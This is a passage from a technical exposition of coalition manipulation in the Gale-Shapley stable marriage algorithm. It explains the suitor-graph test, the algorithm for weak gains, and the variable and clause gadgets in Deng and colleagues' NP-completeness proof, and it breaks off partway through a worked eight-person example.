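| R₁ and R₂ | m₁–w₂, m₂–w₃, m₃–w₁, m₄–w₄ | All four |

This saves much more work in larger markets. A market made up of twenty separate copies of this one has 4²⁰ stable matchings, about a trillion, but only 40 rotations.

Eliminating a rotation never hurts a woman, so the coalition would like to eliminate as many as possible. But its members can influence the matching only through the preference lists they submit, and no choice of lists will eliminate certain closed sets of rotations.

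### The suitor graph

Suppose the coalition has chosen a complete target matching. *Successful Manipulation in Stable Marriage Model with Complete Preference Lists* (Kobayashi and Matsui, 2009) gives a simple test for whether the women can produce it when all of them may choose their lists freely. *Cheating Strategies for the Gale-Shapley Algorithm with Complete Preference Lists* (Kobayashi and Matsui) extends the test to cases where the women outside the coalition report honestly.

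The test works because the men are honest, so the target determines every proposal. Each man proposes to all the women he ranks above his target partner, and then to her. Call a man a rejected suitor of w if he prefers w to his target partner. The suitor graph has a vertex for each man and each woman, and one extra vertex s, the source. Its arrows are as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from each woman to her target partner.
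2. For each manipulator, draw an arrow to her from every one of her rejected suitors.
3. For each honest woman who has rejected suitors, draw an arrow to her only from the one she likes best.
4. For each woman without rejected suitors, draw an arrow to her from s.

By the theorem, the coalition can produce a truly stable target exactly when every other vertex can be reached from s by following the arrows. If the target is not truly stable, the coalition also needs it to be one that no man and honest woman block.

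Take the target that comes from eliminating R₁:

| Woman | Target partner | Rejected suitors |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | m₃ | m₁, m₂ |
| w₂ | m₄ | m₃ |
| w₃ | m₂ | m₃ |
| w₄ | m₁ | None |

The only arrow from s goes to w₄, and an arrow goes from w₄ to m₁. If w₁ is a manipulator, arrows also go from m₁ to w₁, from w₁ to m₃, and from m₃ to both w₂ and w₃, who lead to m₄ and m₂. Everyone is then reachable from s, so the coalition can produce the matching.

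If w₁ is honest, the arrow from m₁ to her disappears, because she prefers m₂ to m₁. Her only incoming arrow then comes from m₂, and the arrows w₁ → m₃ → w₃ → m₂ → w₁ form a loop with no arrows entering from outside. The other three women therefore could not produce this matching even if they all lied.

An arrow from a rejected suitor to a woman means that she can hold him until her target partner arrives. A loop that no arrow enters from outside is a deadlock. *Preference Profile Determining the Proposals in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (Sukegawa and Yamamoto, 2011) gives the smallest example. Man 1 prefers woman b to woman a, and man 2 prefers a to b, while a prefers man 1 and b prefers man 2. For both women to get their favourites, b would have to reject man 1, but with a complete list she can do so only after man 2 proposes to her. Man 2 won't propose to b until a rejects him, and a can't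 reject him until man 1 proposes to her. Each man proposes to his first choice, and the algorithm stops after those two proposals.

The same reasoning proves one half of the theorem. Suppose the algorithm produces the target. For each woman who has rejected suitors, the graph contains an arrow to her from the rejected suitor she ranks highest on her submitted list. She rejected him because of her final partner, so she did it when that partner proposed or later. Now suppose some of these arrows, together with those from women to their partners, formed a loop. Each woman's final partner would be the highest-ranked rejected suitor of the next woman on the loop, who must have rejected him before he proposed to his final partner. Each woman would therefore have made her rejection earlier than the woman before her, all the way round the loop, which is impossible. Since there is no loop, tracing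 the arrows back from any vertex must end at s.

For the other half, suppose s leads to every vertex. We can then choose one incoming arrow for each woman so that the chosen arrows, together with those from women to their partners, form a tree rooted at s. Each manipulator submits a list with her target partner first and the man at the start of her chosen arrow second. (If her arrow comes from s, only her first choice matters.) The target is stable under these lists, and the algorithm gives every man the best partner he has in any stable matching, so no man proposes to anyone below his target partner.

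We can now work outwards from s. A woman with an arrow from s has no rejected suitors, so only her target partner can propose to her, and she gets him. Every woman he prefers to her must have turned him down. If the tree has an arrow from him to a manipulator, he is second on her list, so she must have turned him down for her first choice, who is her target partner. If it has an arrow from him to an honest woman, he is the best of her rejected suitors, so only her target partner can have displaced him. Repeating this step shows that everyone gets their target partner. In the example, the arrow to w₁ comes from m₁, so her list begins m₃, m₁, as in her successful lie earlier.

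Building and searching the graph takes about n² steps, because there are only n² possible man-woman pairs. This speed depends on specifying the whole target matching, since some versions that specify only part of it are NP-complete.

### Groups that no outside man enters

With complete lists, the last woman to receive her first proposal receives only that one. So if a target would give every woman two or more proposals, there is no arrow from s, and no coalition can produce the target. The hardness proof depends on a similar argument that applies within part of a market.

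If no man from outside a group of k men and k women ever proposes to the women in it, no false lists can produce a matching in which every one of these women receives two or more proposals. When the last of the women receives her first proposal, each of the k women holds a man from the group, which accounts for all k men. None of them will propose again unless one of these women rejects him, and she would do that only if she received another proposal. So the last woman receives exactly one proposal. This holds even if the men in the group also propose to women outside it.

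Eliminating R₁ brings w₁ three proposals and w₃ two. This is possible only because m₁ comes in from outside their group, and w₁ can hold him while rejecting m₂, who then proposes to w₃. Eliminating R₂ similarly depends on m₃ proposing to w₂. The outside man in each exchange comes from the other exchange. If both take place, all four women have at least two proposals and no man is left to come in from outside.

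An outside man isn't always enough, as the case of an honest w₁ shows. He must propose to a manipulator, or to an honest woman who prefers him to her other rejected suitors. If no outside man arrives, the coalition's choice of lists makes no difference. The hardness proof relies on this fact to construct a small group of agents in which either of two women can get her favourite man, but not both.

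### The algorithm for weak gains

Deng and colleagues combine rotations and the suitor graph in an algorithm that starts from the honest matching and repeats the following steps:

1. For each remaining rotation, use the suitor graph to test whether the coalition could reach the matching that results from eliminating it together with its remaining predecessors.
2. If at least one rotation passes, choose any of those that do and eliminate it with its predecessors.
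3. If none passes, stop and read the false lists off the suitor graph of the current matching.

After a rotation, each woman in it has a new partner, and her favourite rejected suitor is the man she has just lost. He is now with another woman in the rotation, so the arrows form a loop through all its members. An honest woman in the loop has no other incoming arrow, so the loop can be entered only through a manipulator. The last rotation in any closed set that the coalition can eliminate must therefore include a manipulator, and she gets a better partner. So each step makes at least one member of the coalition better off and none worse off. If no rotation passes the test in the first round, the coalition cannot achieve a weak gain with an outcome that is stable under the true preferences.

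It is less obvious why testing one rotation at a time is enough. Perhaps no single rotation passes with its predecessors, but some larger combination would. Deng and colleagues prove that this can't happen. Suppose the coalition can reach a matching by eliminating some larger closed set. Follow a path from s in its suitor graph to the first person whose partner has changed:

- This person must be a woman, because the only arrow to a man comes from his partner.
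- She must also be a manipulator. She has rejected suitors, so there is no arrow to her from s, and if she were honest her only arrow would come from a man who has also changed partners.
- Everyone before her on the path has kept the same partner, so the path is still there if we eliminate only one rotation that contains her, along with its predecessors.

The path leads into the loop that this last rotation leaves behind. Tracing back from anyone else through each woman's favourite rejected suitor leads either to s or to that loop, so the smaller set also passes the test. The argument also works in later rounds. Deng and colleagues show that the manipulators can submit lists that make the current matching the men's favourite and leave the remaining rotations unchanged, so each round can start afresh from that matching.

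The running time is O(n⁶). There are at most about n² rotations, and each round eliminates at least one, so there are at most about n² rounds. Each round tests at most about n² candidates, and each test takes about n² steps. With 1,000 people on each side, that would be 10¹⁸ steps, although this bound assumes the largest possible number of rotations and a full set of tests in every round.

The final matching is Pareto-optimal for the coalition, meaning that no other truly stable matching within its reach gives one member a better partner without giving another a worse one. If such a matching existed, no honest woman would get a worse partner under it either, by Gonczarowski and Friedgut's theorem applied with the final false lists as the starting point. The matching could then be reached by eliminating further rotations, so at least one of those rotations would still pass the test, and the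 algorithm would not have stopped.

The algorithm can also produce any Pareto-optimal matching. It reaches a particular one if it always chooses a rotation from that matching's closed set. By the argument about larger sets, at least one remaining rotation in the closed set passes the test at each step until all of them have been eliminated.

### Moving one man up the list

Deng and colleagues prove that if the members of a coalition can reach a matching that is stable under the true preferences by permuting their lists, they can also reach it when each manipulator moves at most one man up and leaves the rest of her true list unchanged. She puts this man, her best rejected suitor under the original false list, directly below her target partner. This is a much smaller lie than a list with the target partner and one other man at the top, which may look nothing like her true preferences.

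The men she truly prefers to her target partner can stay where they are on her list, because none of them will propose to her. If one did, he would prefer her to his own partner, and the two of them would block the matching. Of the men who propose, only the best two on her submitted list matter, since she has to hold the second man's proposal until the first proposes. In the earlier example, w₁ moves m₁ above m₂ and changes nothing else. A manipulator who receives only one proposal can submit her true list.

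Vaish and Garg (2017), in *Manipulating Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, prove a similar result for a single liar, who can get the best partner available to her by moving only one man up her list. For the Chinese university leagues, this would mean adding points to one applicant's score. But the theorem assumes that each woman gets one partner, while a university admits many students.

If a coalition uses such lists to reach a Pareto-optimal matching, none of its members can gain by changing her list alone. Suppose one could, and she chose the change that gets her the best man. By the argument for a single liar, the outcome would be stable under the lists used before her change, and no woman would be worse off. Those lists agree with the true ones about which men are better than each woman's current partner, so the outcome would also be stable under the true lists. It would then improve on the coalition's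 matching, contradicting Pareto optimality. The members therefore don't need to enforce their agreement, unlike in the five-by-five market, where w₁ could gain by breaking it.

### Why strict gain needs more

If a strict gain exists, some Pareto-optimal matching provides it, because one can improve any reachable matching to a Pareto-optimal one without making any coalition member worse off. The algorithm can end at every Pareto-optimal matching, so some sequence of choices would find the strict gain. But when several rotations pass the test, it is hard to know which one to choose.

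In the four-by-four market with w₁ and w₂ as the coalition, R₁ and R₂ both pass the test in the first round. If the algorithm chooses R₁, w₄ is the only woman who still receives just one proposal. Eliminating R₂ as well would bring her a second proposal, so R₂ now fails the test and the algorithm stops, with w₁ the only coalition member who gains. If the algorithm chooses R₂ first, only w₂ gains.

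The suitor graph shows whether the coalition can take the next step, but not whether that step will rule out a gain that another member needs later. Going back to try every alternative can take exponential time. For example, the 20 copies of this market have 2²⁰ Pareto-optimal matchings.

Assuming P ≠ NP, Deng and colleagues infer from their hardness theorem that the number of such matchings can't always be polynomial. If it were, one could use the algorithm to list them all and look for a strict gain. The copied market shows directly that the number can grow exponentially, but exponential growth alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. The copies in this market are independent, so one can check each separately and see that w₁ and w₂ never both gain.

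Women who may submit incomplete lists don't face this choice, because they can all get their best stable partners at once. When women can only reorder their lists, a small coalition can still try every combination of partners, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the coalition's size. To prove that no fast method works in general unless P equals NP, we have to connect the members' choices so that one member's gain depends on what several others have chosen.

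## Encoding a true-or-false variable as six men and six women

In the four-by-four market above, either w₁ or w₂ can gain, but not both. This resembles a true-or-false choice, but it can't represent a variable in a proof about strict gains, because the woman who misses out makes the coalition fail. If a market contained even one copy of it, the answer would be no for every formula. Deng and colleagues solve this by adding a smaller gain that both women can always have. The two then compete only for a larger gain, and whoever gets it determines the variable's value.

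Deng and colleagues represent each variable in the market with its own gadget, a group of six men and six women whose preference lists make the group behave like a variable. Their 2018 conference paper states the theorem without the construction, which is in the longer version of the paper. The names below are simpler than the originals, which have two layers of superscripts and subscripts.

### The twelve lists

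The men are a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃, and the women are A₁, A₂, A₃ and B₁, B₂, B₃. The manipulators are A₂ and B₂. For a variable x, the lists begin as follows.

| Man | His list | Woman | Her list |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | A₁, A₂, B₃, … | A₁ | a₂, a₁, … |
| a₂ | A₂, A₁, … | **A₂** | b₃, a₁, a₂, a₃, … |
| a₃ | A₂, A₃, *clause women for x*, B₂, … | A₃ | b₁, a₃, … |
| b₁ | B₁, B₂, A₃, … | B₁ | b₂, b₁, … |
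| b₂ | B₂, B₁, … | **B₂** | a₃, b₁, b₂, b₃, … |
| b₃ | B₂, B₃, *clause women for ¬x*, A₂, … | B₃ | a₁, b₃, … |

Each clause of the formula has a woman L, whose preference list is given with the clause gadget in the next section. The clause women for x are the L's of all clauses containing x, and likewise for ¬x. In the formula (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z), for example, x appears in the first clause and ¬x in the second. In the gadget for x, a₃ therefore ranks A₂, A₃, L₁, B₂, and b₃ ranks B₂, B₃, L₂, A₂. In the gadget for z, L₁ and L₂ swap places.

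The dots stand for everyone else in the market. Their order doesn't matter, because no man gets that far down his list in any outcome relevant to the proof.

Exchanging a with b, A with B, and the literal x with ¬x leaves the gadget's twelve lists unchanged, so anything proved about A₂ also holds for B₂ after the same exchange.

### The honest run

If everyone is honest, a₁ proposes to A₁, while a₂ and a₃ both propose to A₂. A₂ keeps a₂, her third choice, and rejects a₃, who then proposes to A₃ and stays with her. The same happens on the b side. After eight proposals, everyone has the partner with the same letter and number, and neither a₃ nor b₃ has proposed to a clause woman.

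Only A₂ and B₂ receive two proposals in this run, so only they have anyone to reject. Each ends up with her third choice. A₂ would prefer a₁ or b₃, and B₂ would prefer b₁ or a₃.

### How A₂ gets a₁ or b₃

Both of A₂'s useful lies move only a₃, the man she likes least of the four. To get a₁ she reports b₃, a₁, a₃, a₂, and to get b₃ she reports b₃, a₃, a₁, a₂. Suppose the b side has already settled into its honest pairs. The first four proposals on the a side are then the same under both lists:

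1. a₁ proposes to A₁, who holds him.
2. a₂ proposes to A₂, who holds him.
3. a₃ proposes to A₂, who takes him and rejects a₂.
4. a₂ proposes to A₁, who takes him and rejects a₁.

Now a₁ proposes to A₂, and the two lists give different results.

| | A₂ reports b₃, a₁, a₃, a₂ | A₂ reports b₃, a₃, a₁, a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A₂ takes a₁ and rejects a₃ | A₂ keeps a₃ and rejects a₁ |
| 6 | a₃ proposes to A₃, who holds him | a₁ proposes to B₃, who takes him and rejects b₃ |
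| 7 | | b₃ proposes to each clause woman for ¬x and ends up rejected by all of them |
| 8 | | b₃ proposes to A₂, who takes him and rejects a₃ |
| 9 | | a₃ proposes to A₃, who holds him |

With the first list, A₂ gets her second choice after a short exchange on her own side of the gadget, which doesn't affect the b side. With the second list, she rejects her second choice in favour of her fourth, which helps her only because a₁ then proposes to B₃ and displaces b₃. Before b₃ reaches A₂, he has to propose to every clause woman for ¬x. The proof needs those proposals because they transmit the value of x to the rest of the market.

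By symmetry, B₂ can get b₁ by reporting a₃, b₁, b₃, b₂, and she can get a₃ by reporting a₃, b₃, b₁, b₂. In the second case, a₃ proposes to the clause women for x before he proposes to her.

A₂ makes her smaller gain through a rotation in which a₁ moves from A₁ to A₂ and a₂ moves from A₂ to A₁. Her larger gain needs a second rotation, in which a₁ moves from A₂ to B₃ and b₃ moves from B₃ to A₂. The second rotation must also wait until every clause woman on b₃'s list has a partner she prefers to him, since otherwise one of them would accept him before he reached A₂. The definition used by Deng and colleagues leaves out this kind of precedence, but the omission doesn't affect their argument about the gadget, which uses only the fact that a₁ has to reach A₂ before he can move on to B₃.

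### What A₂ and B₂ can get together

In the four-by-four market, two lies that each worked alone failed when combined. Here that happens in only one of four cases. Both women gain only if A₂ is matched with a₁ or b₃ and B₂ with b₁ or a₃.

| A₂ gets | B₂ gets | Visits to clause women | Women in the gadget with only one proposal | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (second) | b₁ (second) | None | A₃ and B₃ | Yes |
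| b₃ (first) | b₁ (second) | b₃ visits those for ¬x | A₃ | Yes |
| a₁ (second) | a₃ (first) | a₃ visits those for x | B₃ | Yes |
| b₃ (first) | a₃ (first) | Both men would make their visits | None | No |

To reach any of the first three combinations, each woman submits the list that would get her the same man if she were lying alone. When both go for the smaller gain, the two exchanges take place on separate sides and don't affect each other.

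When A₂ tries to get b₃ and B₂ tries to get b₁, their lies interact, but harmlessly. As part of her own plan, B₂ holds b₃ until b₁ proposes to her, and b₃ then proposes to B₃. B₃ rejects him at once if she already holds a₁, and otherwise when a₁ proposes. Either way, b₃ goes on past the clause women to A₂.

In the suitor graph for this outcome, the only arrow from the source s into the gadget goes to A₃, because she is the only one of the six women without a rejected suitor. From her the arrows run A₃ → a₃ → A₂ → b₃, then split into b₃ → B₂ → b₁ → B₁ → b₂ and b₃ → B₃ → a₁ → A₁ → a₂. Together these paths cover all twelve people. In the mirror-image outcome, where B₂ gets a₃, the arrow from s goes to B₃ instead.

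If both women go for their first choices, they block each other. A₂ holds a₃ while she waits for b₃, and B₂ holds b₃ while she waits for a₃. Meanwhile, a₁ has moved on to B₃ and b₁ to A₃, and both women accept. After twelve proposals every woman in the gadget has a man and nobody has any reason to move:

- A₂ has a₃ and B₂ has b₃, the last of the four men named on each woman's true list.
- A₁, A₃, B₁ and B₃, who all told the truth, have their first choices.
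- No clause woman has received a visit from either man.

### Why no other lies help

The exclusion proof has to cover all the lists the coalition could submit, because one pair of lists failing doesn't show that every pair fails, and coalition members in other gadgets might help. It shows that no permutations of the coalition's lists can produce a truly stable matching in which A₂ has b₃ and B₂ has a₃.

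Suppose some lists did. The final partners again determine who must have proposed to whom:

1. To reach B₂, a₃ must already have proposed to A₂ and A₃. To reach A₂, b₃ must already have proposed to B₂ and B₃. So A₂ and B₂ each heard from both a₃ and b₃.
2. A₃ is honest and rejected a₃. The only man she prefers to him is b₁, so b₁ proposed to her as well. By the same reasoning, a₁ proposed to B₃ as well as b₃.
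3. Before b₁ got to A₃, B₁ had rejected him. She is honest too and prefers only b₂ to him, so b₂ proposed to her. By the same reasoning, A₁ heard from both a₁ and a₂.

Each of the six women has then received at least two proposals. As shown in the previous section, this can happen in a group of six men and six women only if a man from outside the group proposes to one of the women. The remaining step is to show that no outside man does.

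Every man in the gadget is the true first choice of the last woman named on his list: B₃ for a₁, A₁ for a₂, B₂ for a₃, A₃ for b₁, B₁ for b₂ and A₂ for b₃. If a man were matched with someone lower on his list, he would prefer the last named woman to his partner, and she would prefer him to anyone else, so the two would block the matching. So in any matching that is stable under the true preferences, no man is matched with a woman from the part of his list shown as dots.

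The same is true of the men in every other variable gadget, and the clause men in the next section have lists of the same kind. Every woman on an outside man's list is either in his own gadget or a clause woman, so no outside man ever proposes to these six women, and the supposed matching can't exist.

Deng and colleagues reach the same contradiction through rotations. They list the exchanges needed for both women to get their favourites and note that together these give each of the six women a second proposal. Counting directly from the lists has the advantage of showing where the proof uses true stability. The first half of the argument holds for any outcome, stable or not. We need true stability only to rule out outside men, since without it a man could continue into the arbitrary tail of his list and propose to anyone.

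The excluded matching is itself truly stable. With the clause women removed from the lists, the gadget on its own has nine truly stable matchings, because A₂ can have a₂, a₁ or b₃ and B₂ can independently have b₂, b₁ or a₃. A₂ and B₂ can reach eight of them. The ninth is the excluded matching, in which all six women get their first choice.

If the office accepted incomplete lists, they could also reach that one by having A₂ list only b₃ and B₂ list only a₃. Both a₃ and b₃ would then make their visits in the full market, so x would count as true in some clauses and false in others, and the gadget would no longer represent a variable.

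### Reading off the value of x

If B₂ has a₃, then a₃ has visited the clauses containing x, and we read x as true. If A₂ has b₃, then b₃ has visited the clauses containing ¬x, and we read x as false. The exclusion proof guarantees that we never read x as both true and false.

If A₂ has a₁ and B₂ has b₁, neither man has proposed to a clause woman, so no clause depends on x to be satisfied and we can give x either value. This third combination also can't be the coalition's best, because either woman could still switch to the lie that gets her favourite without making any other coalition member worse off. Therefore, in a Pareto-optimal matching that gives every manipulator a strict gain, exactly one of A₂ and B₂ has her first choice, and the gadget has exactly two states.

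The appendix by Deng and colleagues gives the opposite reading, with x true when A₂ has b₃, which seems to be a sign error. In their printed lists, b₃ visits the clauses that contain ¬x, so their reading would count those clauses as satisfied when x is true and ¬x is therefore false. Swapping either the two readings or the two blocks of clause women fixes the problem, and neither swap affects the exclusion proof.

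### What a variable gadget has to provide

Other hardness proofs about stable matching also use a small group of agents with two possible states, and some use fewer than twelve agents. The variable gadget in *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018) has four agents, t, f, x and x̄. Every stable matching pairs either t with x and f with x̄, which means true, or f with x and t with x̄, which means false.

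Hu and Plaxton (2026), in *Hospitals/Residents with Inseparable Couples*, study a market where some applicants are couples who take up two places at the same hospital. They prove that it is NP-hard to find a stable assignment, meaning one that no hospital and group of residents would want to upset. The core of their variable gadget has five residents, three hospitals, and exactly two stable assignments.

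In both of these problems, any stable outcome is a solution, so two stable outcomes are enough to encode a choice. In the coalition problem, the women must be able to bring about each state of the gadget by lying, so two truly stable matchings aren't enough. The choice in Deng, Shen and Tang's gadget comes from the one truly stable matching that the women cannot reach.

The strict-gain condition adds a requirement that the other two proofs don't have. Both manipulators must be able to gain whichever value x takes, without help from the clauses. Otherwise a variable could make the coalition fail even when the formula is satisfiable. The exchanges that give A₂ and B₂ their second choices meet this requirement. They are always available and send nobody to a clause woman, so the women can gain without making any clause true.

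The gadget also has to pass the chosen value to the clauses. Here, a₃ moves down his list to the clause women only when x is true, and b₃ does so only when x is false. In Hu and Plaxton's gadget, the value determines which residents still need a place. Four residents, b₁ to b₄, compete with two couples for two extra hospitals. The true assignment places b₁ and b₂ and leaves b₃ and b₄ unplaced, and the false one does the reverse.

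Finally, no proposal may enter the gadget from outside, because in this construction a single one could break it. Suppose that in the earlier deadlock, where A₂ holds a₃ and B₂ holds b₃, a man z from outside proposes to A₂, who has put him just below b₃ on her false list. She accepts z and rejects a₃. A₃, who already has b₁, and the clause women for x all reject a₃, so he proposes to B₂, who accepts him and rejects b₃. B₃, who already has a₁, and the clause women for ¬x all reject b₃, so he proposes to A₂, who accepts him and rejects z. Both manipulators now have their favourites, and x has counted as both true and false.

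One has to check for such leaks in the whole market, since a gadget that works in isolation may fail once it is connected to others. Hu and Plaxton prove two general lemmas that shorten this check for their problem. The lemmas compare the full market with a smaller one made up of a gadget's hospitals and every resident who lists at least one of them. Any group that blocks at one of these hospitals in the full market also blocks in the smaller market. The converse can fail only for groups that include a resident who prefers some hospital outside the smaller market, so only these groups need a separate check.

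Hu and Plaxton's proof builds on an earlier one by McDermid and Manlove, which lists all the agents of the market together. When Hu and Plaxton separated the earlier proof into gadgets, they found that they could remove two residents and two hospitals from its variable gadget.

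## Encoding clauses and proving the equivalence

The variable gadget for x sends a₃ to the clause women for x when x is true, and b₃ to the clause women for ¬x when x is false. The last part of the reduction is a separate small group of people for each clause, in which one coalition member gains if at least one of these men is sent there and can't gain otherwise. Deng and colleagues use two men and two women per clause.

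### The clause gadget

The men are l and r, and the women are L and R. R belongs to the coalition, and L reports honestly. For the clause (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z), the lists begin as follows.

| Person | List |
|---|---|
| l | L, R, … |
| r | R, L, … |
| L | r, a₃ of x, a₃ of y, b₃ of z, l, … |
| **R** | l, r, … |

In every clause, L ranks one man per literal between r and l. For the literal x, this man is the a₃ of x, and for ¬x, he is the b₃ of x. We call these men the clause's visitors. Their order among themselves doesn't matter.

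If no visitor comes, l proposes to L and r proposes to R. Each woman would rather have the other man, but neither receives a second proposal. Sukegawa and Yamamoto's smallest example of a deadlock has the same structure. The exchange both women want is a rotation, so the resulting matching is stable under the true preferences, but the coalition cannot start the exchange.

A visitor can start it. Suppose the a₃ of x proposes to L:

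1. L prefers a₃ to l, so she takes a₃ and rejects l.
2. l proposes to R, who takes him and rejects r.
3. r proposes to L, who takes him and rejects a₃.
4. a₃ proposes to the next woman on his list.

L and R have now exchanged partners, and each has her first choice. a₃ is in the same position as if L had rejected him at once, so he can go on to the other clauses that contain x and finally to B₂. L rejects any visitor who arrives after the exchange, because she is already with r. If another visitor arrives during the exchange, L keeps the one she prefers until r comes back, and the other moves on.

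R gains here while submitting her true list, and she has no useful lie of her own. She is in the coalition because it fails unless she gains, which depends on what A₂ and B₂ do in the variable gadgets. This dependence connects the members' choices, which were unconnected in the 20 separate copies of the four-by-four market.

L must rank the visitors below r and above l. If she ranked l above them, she would reject every visitor at once and R would never gain, so the answer would be no for every formula. If she ranked a visitor above r, she would keep the visitor and reject r. The visitor would then never reach the manipulator waiting for him in the variable gadget, and r would continue into the unspecified part of his list, where he could propose to anyone.

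### When R can gain

The four steps above show that one visit is enough when R is honest. The proof must cover any lists the coalition might submit, as long as the outcome is truly stable. We argue from the final partners, as in the variable gadget.

The last woman l names is R, who ranks him first, and the last woman r names is L, who ranks him first. If either man were matched with someone lower on his list, he and the last woman he names would block the matching. So either l is matched with L and r with R, or l is matched with R and r with L. In both cases, no visitor can be matched with L.

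In a truly stable outcome, no man in the market goes beyond the women named on his list, so very few outsiders can propose to L or R. The men a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ name only women in their own variable gadget, and the l and r of another clause name only their own two women. The only other outsiders are the men a₃ and b₃. Each of them names L only if the clause contains his literal, and none of them names R.

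Now suppose R gains. The only man she prefers to r is l, so she is matched with l, and L is matched with r. The man l must have proposed to L before proposing to R, and r must have proposed to R before proposing to L, so both women have received at least two proposals. In a group of two men and two women, this requires a proposal from outside, and we have just seen that it can only come from a visitor to L.

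That visitor can't have stayed with L, or with any other clause woman, because every clause has its own l and r to fill its two places. He has also already left the women he ranks above L, so he must have reached the last woman on his list, who is B₂ if he is a₃ and A₂ if he is b₃.

For the converse, suppose the clause contains x and B₂ is matched with a₃. Since a₃ ranks L above B₂, he proposed to L and she rejected him. L is honest, so she ends up with someone she prefers to a₃. She can only be matched with l or r, and she ranks l below a₃, so her partner is r. That leaves l for R, who gains. The same argument works for ¬x, with A₂ and b₃ in place of B₂ and a₃.

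In every truly stable outcome that the coalition can produce, then, R gains if and only if

- the clause contains x for some variable x whose B₂ has a₃, or
- the clause contains ¬x for some variable x whose A₂ has b₃.

If we read x as true when B₂ has a₃ and as false when A₂ has b₃, R gains exactly when her clause contains a true literal.

### The size of the market

Each variable contributes six men and six women, and two of the women are manipulators. Each clause contributes two men and two women, and one of the women is a manipulator. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore becomes a market with 6n + 2m people on each side and a coalition of 2n + m women.

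The formula (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) gives 22 men, 22 women and eight manipulators. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives 1,400 men, 1,400 women and 600 manipulators. The preference lists then contain about 3.9 million names in total, which a computer can write out almost immediately. Writing them only requires looking up which clauses contain which literals, so the translation takes polynomial time.

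The coalition always contains between a third and a half of the women, so the hard instances are far from both easy cases, where the coalition is a single woman or all the women.

### The theorem

Deng and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a coalition of women can all gain by permuting their lists. The proof must show that the problem is in NP and that the coalition in the constructed market succeeds if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

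The problem is in NP for every market, as shown earlier, with the false lists as the certificate. No member needs to move more than one man up her list, so the certificate can give just the man each member moves, if any, and his new position.

### From a satisfying assignment to false lists

Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula. Every R submits her true list. In each variable gadget, the two manipulators submit lists that begin as follows, with everyone else below in any order.

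| Value of x | A₂ submits | A₂ gets | B₂ submits | B₂ gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | b₃, a₁, a₃, a₂ | a₁ | a₃, b₃, b₁, b₂ | a₃ |
| False | b₃, a₃, a₁, a₂ | b₃ | a₃, b₁, b₃, b₂ | b₁ |

Each of these lies would get the woman who tells it the same man if she were lying alone. Deng and colleagues have the women combine them. This step is worth checking, which we can do with the suitor graph, because the four-by-four market has two lies that work separately but fail together, and here many variable gadgets act at once and share clause women.

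The target matching depends on the truth assignment. If x is true, its gadget should end with the pairs A₁–a₂, A₂–a₁, A₃–b₁, B₁–b₂, B₂–a₃ and B₃–b₃. If x is false, the pairs are the same but with a and b swapped, and A and B swapped. In every clause, L should be matched with r and R with l.

This target is stable under the true preferences. In a gadget where x is true, the only women without their first choice are A₂ and B₃. A₂ prefers b₃, but he has B₃, whom he ranks above A₂. B₃ prefers a₁, but he has A₂, whom he ranks above B₃. The case where x is false is symmetric. In every clause gadget, both women have their first choice.

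It remains to show that everyone in the suitor graph is reachable from the source s. The last section showed this for everyone in the variable gadgets, using paths that don't pass through any clause. In each clause gadget, L's rejected suitors are l and all the visitors who come to her. At least one visitor comes, because the assignment makes some literal in the clause true. L is honest, so her only incoming arrow is from the rejected suitor she likes best, who is a visitor because she ranks every visitor above l. The path then continues L → r → R → l, so everyone in the clause gadget is reachable too.

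The coalition can therefore produce the target. The suitor graph method puts a woman's target partner first on her list and the man at the start of the incoming arrow second. The lists in the table follow this method, except that one woman in each gadget ranks another man first. For example, A₂ ranks b₃ first when x is true. This doesn't affect the matching, because b₃ stops at B₃ and never proposes to A₂.

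Every manipulator gains. In each variable gadget, one of A₂ and B₂ moves from her third choice to her first and the other from her third to her second. Each R moves from her second choice to her first.

If a clause had no true literal, l would be the only suitor L rejected. The arrows L → r → R → l → L would then form a loop that no arrow enters from outside, so the target would be unreachable.

### From false lists to a satisfying assignment

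Now suppose the coalition has false lists that produce a truly stable outcome in which every member gains. These lists need not resemble the ones in the table, so we set x using only who is matched with whom. We set x to true if B₂ has a₃, to false if A₂ has b₃, and to either value if neither is the case.

The exclusion proof for the variable gadget shows that B₂ can't have a₃ while A₂ has b₃, so this rule never assigns x two values. Every R has gained, so each clause contains either some x whose B₂ has a₃ or some ¬x whose A₂ has b₃. Our rule makes that literal true in both cases, so the assignment satisfies the formula.

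This direction of the proof never uses the gains of A₂ and B₂. All the difficulty comes from the women R, who have to rely on other people's lies.

In the two-clause formula above, setting x to true and y and z to false sends the a₃ of x and the b₃ of z to L₁, and the b₃ of y to L₂. L₁ and L₂ each get a visitor, so R₁ and R₂ both gain. If y is also true, its a₃ goes to L₁ instead of its b₃ going to L₂, and L₂ gets no visitors. The second clause is false under that assignment, and correspondingly R₂ keeps r₂ and the coalition fails.

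### A full example with eight people on each side

The formula (x) has one variable and one clause with a single literal. Its market has eight men and eight women, and the manipulators are A₂, B₂ and R. The gadgets work for clauses of any length, but if a strict 3-SAT clause is needed, the clause can be written as x ∨ x ∨ x, with L listing a₃ only once.

| Man | His list | Woman | Her true list |
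|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | A₁, A₂, B₃, … | A₁ | a₂, a₁, … |
| a₂ | A₂, A₁, … | **A₂** | b₃, a₁, a₂, a₃, … |
| a₃ | A₂, A₃, L, B₂, … | A₃ | b₁, a₃, … |
| b₁ | B₁, B₂, A₃, … | B₁ | b₂, b₁, … |
| b₂ | B₂, B₁, … | **B₂** | a₃, b₁, b₂, b₃, … |
| b₃ | B₂, B₃, A₂, … | B₃ | a₁, b₃, … |
| l | L, R, … | L | r, a₃, l, … |
| r | R, L, … | **R** | l, r, … |

When everyone reports honestly, the matching takes ten proposals and pairs everyone with the person of the same letter and number. To make x true, A₂ reports b₃, a₁, a₃, a₂, and B₂ reports a₃, b₃, b₁, b₂, while R reports honestly. The order of proposals doesn't affect the outcome, so we can let the a side propose first.

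| | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ to A₁ | A₁ holds a₁ |
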